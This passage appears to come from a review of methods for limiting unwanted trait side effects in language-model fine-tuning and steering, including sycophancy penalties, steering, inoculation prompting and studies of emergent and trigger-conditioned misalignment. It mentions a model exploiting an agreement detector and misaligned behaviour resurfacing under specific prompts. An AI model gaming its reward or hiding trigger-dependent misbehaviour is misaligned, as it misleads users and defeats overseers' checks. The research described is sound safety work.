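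Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, penalising the total gap between target and output. Each request was to change either reading difficulty or formality and keep the other the same. They also trained versions with a penalty on only miscalibration (error along the requested direction) or only orthogonality (the share of movement at right angles to it). The table shows average results on new texts.

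| Method | Total error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 rewrites | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training the model to reduce the total error cut that error by 60 per cent. The improvement came from lower miscalibration, while orthogonality, the share of the total movement that is a side effect, rose slightly. The original model had an unfair advantage on orthogonality because it returned 13 per cent of the texts unchanged, and an exact copy has no side effects. The trained model stopped copying and edited much more heavily. However, a model that moves a text further with the same orthogonality also causes a larger side effect.

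Training on one part of the error made the other part worse. Training on miscalibration alone more than doubled orthogonality, which measures unrequested changes in other traits. If the reward ignores formality, a rewrite that becomes far too formal scores as well as one that doesn't. Training on orthogonality alone almost eliminated these unrequested changes but raised miscalibration to 1.463. A model that changes nothing has a miscalibration of exactly 1, so some of these rewrites must have moved the wrong way or more than twice as far as requested.

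Surprisingly, the model trained only on miscalibration ended up more miscalibrated than the model trained on the total error. Chang and colleagues suspect overfitting. When the reward doesn't measure a trait, many different rewrites tie for the best score, and the model may learn habits that work only for the training texts.

The researchers also tested the model on requests to change both traits at once, a kind it had not seen in training. After training, average orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322 when the two changes went in the same direction and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 when they went in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues interpret the smaller gap between the two cases as more independent control of the traits, but it shrank mainly because results got worse on the easier, same-direction requests. Some of that increase may come from uneven progress on the two requested traits,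 which also counts as orthogonality.

Best-of-N sampling needs no training. The developer generates several rewrites and keeps the one closest to the target, so extra samples bring the result nearer to the target rather than past it. In the main test, on four traits, the best of four rewrites by Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. Beyond four rewrites, each doubling reduced the error by at most 0.031, so even 128 rewrites could not have brought it below about 0.25.

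Sampling suits occasional requests, and training suits a product that handles many similar ones. Both need a numerical target and a way to score the output, and a user who asks for "slightly" more formality provides neither.

### Capping a side effect

A developer may want to keep an ordinary reward and prevent only one side effect. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that stops reward training from increasing sycophancy. It applies to prompts in which the user holds a false belief:

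corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The right size for the penalty is:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ ÷ m₀), or zero if this is negative

As before, β is the dose, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × reward) among agreeing and correcting answers. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, λ is 0.5 at any dose and cancels that advantage.

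The right penalty is less obvious when rewards vary. In the earlier example, one agreeing answer in ten gave dangerous advice. Agreeing answers had the lower average reward, but training at β = 1 still made them more common. The formula gives a penalty of 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 4, so a developer who increases β has to recalculate the penalty.

The corrected policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy among all policies that don't increase agreement on these prompts. It changes the balance between answers that agree and answers that correct, but keeps the relative probabilities within each group as ordinary training would set them. If ordinary training would have reduced agreement, λ is zero and the two policies are the same.

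The penalty holds sycophancy at its starting level, which may already be too high. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model under strong pressure may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a claim through selective emphasis. The developer must also know which users are wrong, because penalizing all agreement would push the model towards rejecting correct claims.

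Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds average agreement steady. Agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others. They did not test their penalty in training, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

Constrained RLHF extends this idea to several scores at once. The developer sets a limit on the average of each component of the reward, such as warmth or length, and training adjusts the component's weight until the average is within its limit. In the earlier warmth example, where the reward always rises, β = 4 took average warmth from 3 to 7. With a cap at 5, training would halve the weight on warmth and bring the average to exactly 5.

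Agreement, which had a correlation of 0.5 with warmth, would still rise by 1 unless it were also capped. Also holding agreement at its starting level would require a larger weight on warmth and a negative weight on agreement, which would raise the KL divergence from the base policy from 2 to 2.67. At a correlation of 0.9, the divergence would be 10.5, because the model would have to rely on the rare answers that are warm without agreeing. Capping a closely related trait therefore pushes the model much further from its base policy, where the reward model is less reliable. These caps also control only averages, so half the answers could be too cold and half too warm.

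### Choosing a steering strength

For activation steering, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength, α, in two steps. The developer first finds the largest strength at which the model still works normally. Signs that the strength is too high include a few tokens taking almost all the probability and answers that no longer depend on the prompt. From the strengths up to that maximum, the developer then picks the one that makes the trait most common while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

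This narrows the search and protects coherence, but the second step maximizes the trait within the budget. A developer who wants moderate warmth should instead choose the smallest strength that reaches the target, then check that it fits the budget.

The best steering strength, α, varies between prompts, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also suggest adapting it to each one. They leave a rule for doing so to future work.

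### Steering only where it is needed

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares steering at a fixed strength with two methods that steer each token differently. All three use a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers, or compassionate from dismissive ones. A token's score is the position of its activation along this direction, and a classifier sets the boundary between the two groups.

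Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) adds the same amount to every token. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) and Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) change only tokens below the boundary. StTP moves them to a fixed score among the honest answers. StMP reflects them across the boundary, so tokens farther below it move farther.

The next table illustrates the difference with a boundary at 0, an average score of 2 for honest answers and −2 for dishonest ones.

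| Token's score before steering | SwFC | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

SwFC pushes the token that was already honest far beyond the honest average.

The researchers tested the methods on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, using system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive. For each method, they chose the settings that raised the trait most while keeping at least 90 per cent of normal coherence. In Llama, honesty reached roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion 71 to 78, with coherence between 87 and 95. At its best setting, SwFC raised the traits about as much as the other two methods.

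The methods differed in their side effects. SwFC lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, even at its best settings, and small changes of layer or strength could make it much worse. It also caused the most repetition in long conversations. When the researchers steered towards compassion, coherence fell over ten turns with SwFC but held up with StTP and StMP. StMP preserved general ability best, and in the honesty conversations it caused no more repetition than an honest prompt without steering.

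StTP reduced Llama's general ability when steering for honesty. Many ordinary prompts scored near or below the honesty boundary, so the method altered text unrelated to lying. Other conditional methods decide once per prompt whether to steer, for example by steering only if a request looks harmful. A badly placed threshold would cause the same problem for these methods.

The honesty direction also worked in situations the researchers hadn't used to build it. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, StTP raised Llama's honesty from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. Fine-tuning another copy on risky financial advice had lowered its score to 46.2 per cent, and StTP raised it to 79.4. If the aim was to restore the model's earlier level of about 56 per cent, StTP overshot by about 23 points, though few developers would object to the extra honesty.

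The same steering could be unwelcome in tasks that require deception. In the game Among Us, "impostors" win by deceiving the other players. Steering the impostors with StTP raised their opponents' win rate from 49 to 95 per cent. This is impressive evidence that the direction affects honesty in new settings, but it would make the game worse for someone who wanted to play against a competent impostor.

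### Adjusting the strength during generation

A feedback controller measures an internal signal of the trait and adjusts the steering to bring that signal to a set level. Suppose the signal would be 4 without steering and the target is 10. A proportional controller adds K times the remaining error to the signal. At K = 1 the signal settles at 7, where the error of 3 produces a correction of 3. At K = 4 it settles at 8.8. Some offset always remains, because the correction would fall to zero if the signal reached the target.

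The accumulating term described earlier removes this offset. It also helps when prompts start from different levels. A fixed addition of 6 raises a starting level of 2 to 8 and a starting level of 6 to 12, while a controller with an accumulating term can bring both to 10.

Nguyen and colleagues report that their controller, which also damps temporary overshoot, consistently beat existing steering methods across several model families. The developer still has to find out which internal level produces the desired text, because a controller can hold the wrong level very accurately.

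### Keeping an unwanted trait out of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning examples often contain a trait the developer wants along with one they don't. Preventative steering adds a vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector supplies the trait, the model can fit the examples without learning the trait in its weights.

Adding the vector during training can also overshoot. The weights learn roughly the level of the trait in the examples minus the boost from the vector. Suppose a model scores 20 for hallucination and the examples would raise it to 70. A vector that adds 50 points leaves the weights at 20, as intended. If the examples are clean and would keep the score at 20, training has to cancel the whole boost, so removing the vector afterward leaves the model below its original level.

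In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) found that the method could hold a trait at its original level or push it below that level in Qwen2.5-7B. They taught the model 1,000 recent facts, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6 to 93 per cent but also made it hallucinate more on other questions. Preventative steering returned hallucination to its original score of about 20 and kept accuracy at 79 per cent. Subtracting the vector from the finished model reduced hallucination by the same amount, but accuracy fell to 37 per cent. When they used preventative steering with clean medical data, hallucination and sycophancy both fell from their original levels to about zero.

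Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found a case where the side effect of steering was larger than the intended effect, reported in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on answers full of hallucinations and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the strongest preventative steering.

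| Model | Hallucination after strongest steering | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Hallucination stayed far above its level before fine-tuning, so the method undershot badly on the trait it was meant to control. The method may have worked better for Chen and Arditi partly because they steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered only one. The drop in harmful compliance was probably welcome, since fine-tuning on the hallucinated answers seems to have damaged the models' safeguards. But the models may also have started refusing harmless requests, which Tang and colleagues didn't test.

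Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, with safety scores rising on some tests and falling on others. General knowledge scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points in any of these experiments, so testing general knowledge alone would have missed these effects. Each result comes from a single run.

Inoculation prompting replaces the vector with an instruction. During training, the developer uses the system prompt to tell the model to show the unwanted trait, and removes this instruction afterwards. Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instruction narrows the gap between what the model would write anyway and what the examples contain, which leaves less for training to change.

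Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch an explanation of when the method works. Training moves each trait to the level shown in the examples, and only part of that change carries over once the instruction is removed. Suppose a model starts at 3 for warmth and 2 for sycophancy, the examples show 8 and 7, and 60 per cent of any change carries over. How sycophantic the model ends up then depends on how sycophantic the instruction makes it before training.

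| Sycophancy under the instruction | Sycophancy afterwards | Warmth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (too weak) | 3.8 | 6 |
| 7 (matches the examples) | 2 | 6 |
| 9 (too strong) | 0.8 | 6 |

Sycophancy stays unchanged only if the instruction matches the examples, and even then warmth falls short of 8. If the instruction also made the model warmer during training, the model would have less warmth left to learn and the shortfall would grow. Side effects in real experiments can be harder to explain. Tan and colleagues found that inoculating a model against writing in Spanish changed how well it learned to write in capital letters, but they could not identify why.

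### Comparing the methods directly

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested how well these methods stop narrow training from causing wider misbehaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on harmful legal, medical or security advice. A good method would let the model learn the narrow behaviour, which stands in for whatever a customer wants to teach, but keep it out of answers to unrelated questions. In a separate test, they trained a smaller model on school maths problems with reinforcement learning. The first three columns below are averages over the four code and advice datasets.

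| Method | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Narrow behaviour learned | Incoherent answers elsewhere | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 87.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 91.0% |
| 5% random benign data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 91.3% |
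| 5% selected benign data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | not tested |

Preventative steering stopped the most misalignment from spreading but also blocked over a third of the intended learning. It failed completely in reinforcement learning, where accuracy fell well below the 66.3 per cent the model had scored before training. The model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, and steering it with a vector for evil probably spoiled those answers. Inoculation prompting kept nearly all the intended behaviour but failed to prevent most of the misalignment, although it worked better in a 32-billion-parameter model.

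The KL penalty kept answers coherent but blocked some useful learning. When Kaczér and colleagues taught the model arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, accuracy reached 30 to 38 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at or near zero with the penalty. The penalty didn't hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a more realistic task that was also new to the model.

Selected benign data gave the best balance. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that were much more likely under an aligned model than under misaligned models, then removed refusals, which had been making answers less coherent. As in the earlier calculation about bad car advice, the most useful examples are ones only the good character would write. These fine-tuning results also come from single runs.

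Early stopping is easy to try, but it works only if the model learns the intended trait before it develops the side effect. Ibrahim and colleagues' models gained most of their warmth within two epochs, so later epochs added little. In the earlier experiment on school maths, though, most side effects appeared before the intended learning, and in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests the two grew together.

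*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, where both a wanted and an unwanted trait would normally spread to new prompts. The KL penalty had prevented misalignment well for Kaczér and colleagues, but it did worst overall in this test, across nine combinations of model and traits. The difference makes sense because the penalty limits all spread, which becomes a drawback when the developer wants one trait to spread.

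In their own method, Riché and colleagues train a small add-on to the model's weights to produce the unwanted trait, attach it during fine-tuning and then discard it. Versions of this method gave the best trade-offs on average, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. The method clearly helped with traits that an instruction can't produce, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it. In general, methods that suppressed more of the unwanted trait also kept less of the wanted one.

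### When a removed trait comes back

A method can leave the unwanted behaviour in place even when the model passes standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned.

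The effect was stronger with insecure code. In models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent on the standard questions, even when the code made up 90 per cent of the data. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, a model trained on data with only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. Training on 10,000 benign chats after the insecure code didn't fully remove the problem either.

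Inoculation prompting can create new triggers for unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts similar in form to the training instruction could bring the behaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. Riché and colleagues found that telling a model it was not a malicious, evil assistant could make it behave like one. They found far fewer such triggers with the simplest version of their add-on, perhaps because no prompt can restore weights the developer has discarded.

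Inoculation is still useful despite these triggers. According to Riché and colleagues, Anthropic researchers cut misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent when they used it in production reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues also saw less conditional misalignment when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, although some remained.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced the problem by showing the model when not to misbehave. They gave the inoculation instruction to most examples, but set aside 5 per cent that showed only the wanted trait. They paired this set with varied ordinary prompts and repeated it until it made up a quarter of training. Compared with standard inoculation, the unwanted trait appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it, in all six combinations of model and traits. This held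 even for types of prompt not used in training. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait.

Mixing flawed examples into the clean group substantially increased the unwanted trait, while inoculating some clean examples by mistake did little harm. It is therefore safer for a developer to keep doubtful examples out of the clean group. The model will still show the unwanted trait when a prompt asks for it.

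Preventative steering and every form of inoculation require the developer to name the unwanted trait before training starts. That is possible for sycophancy, but OpenAI could hardly have inoculated its models against mentioning goblins before anyone had noticed goblins in their output. With a KL penalty or a random sample of benign data, the developer doesn't have to predict the trait, so either can be worth using even when a targeted method would better limit the known side effects.
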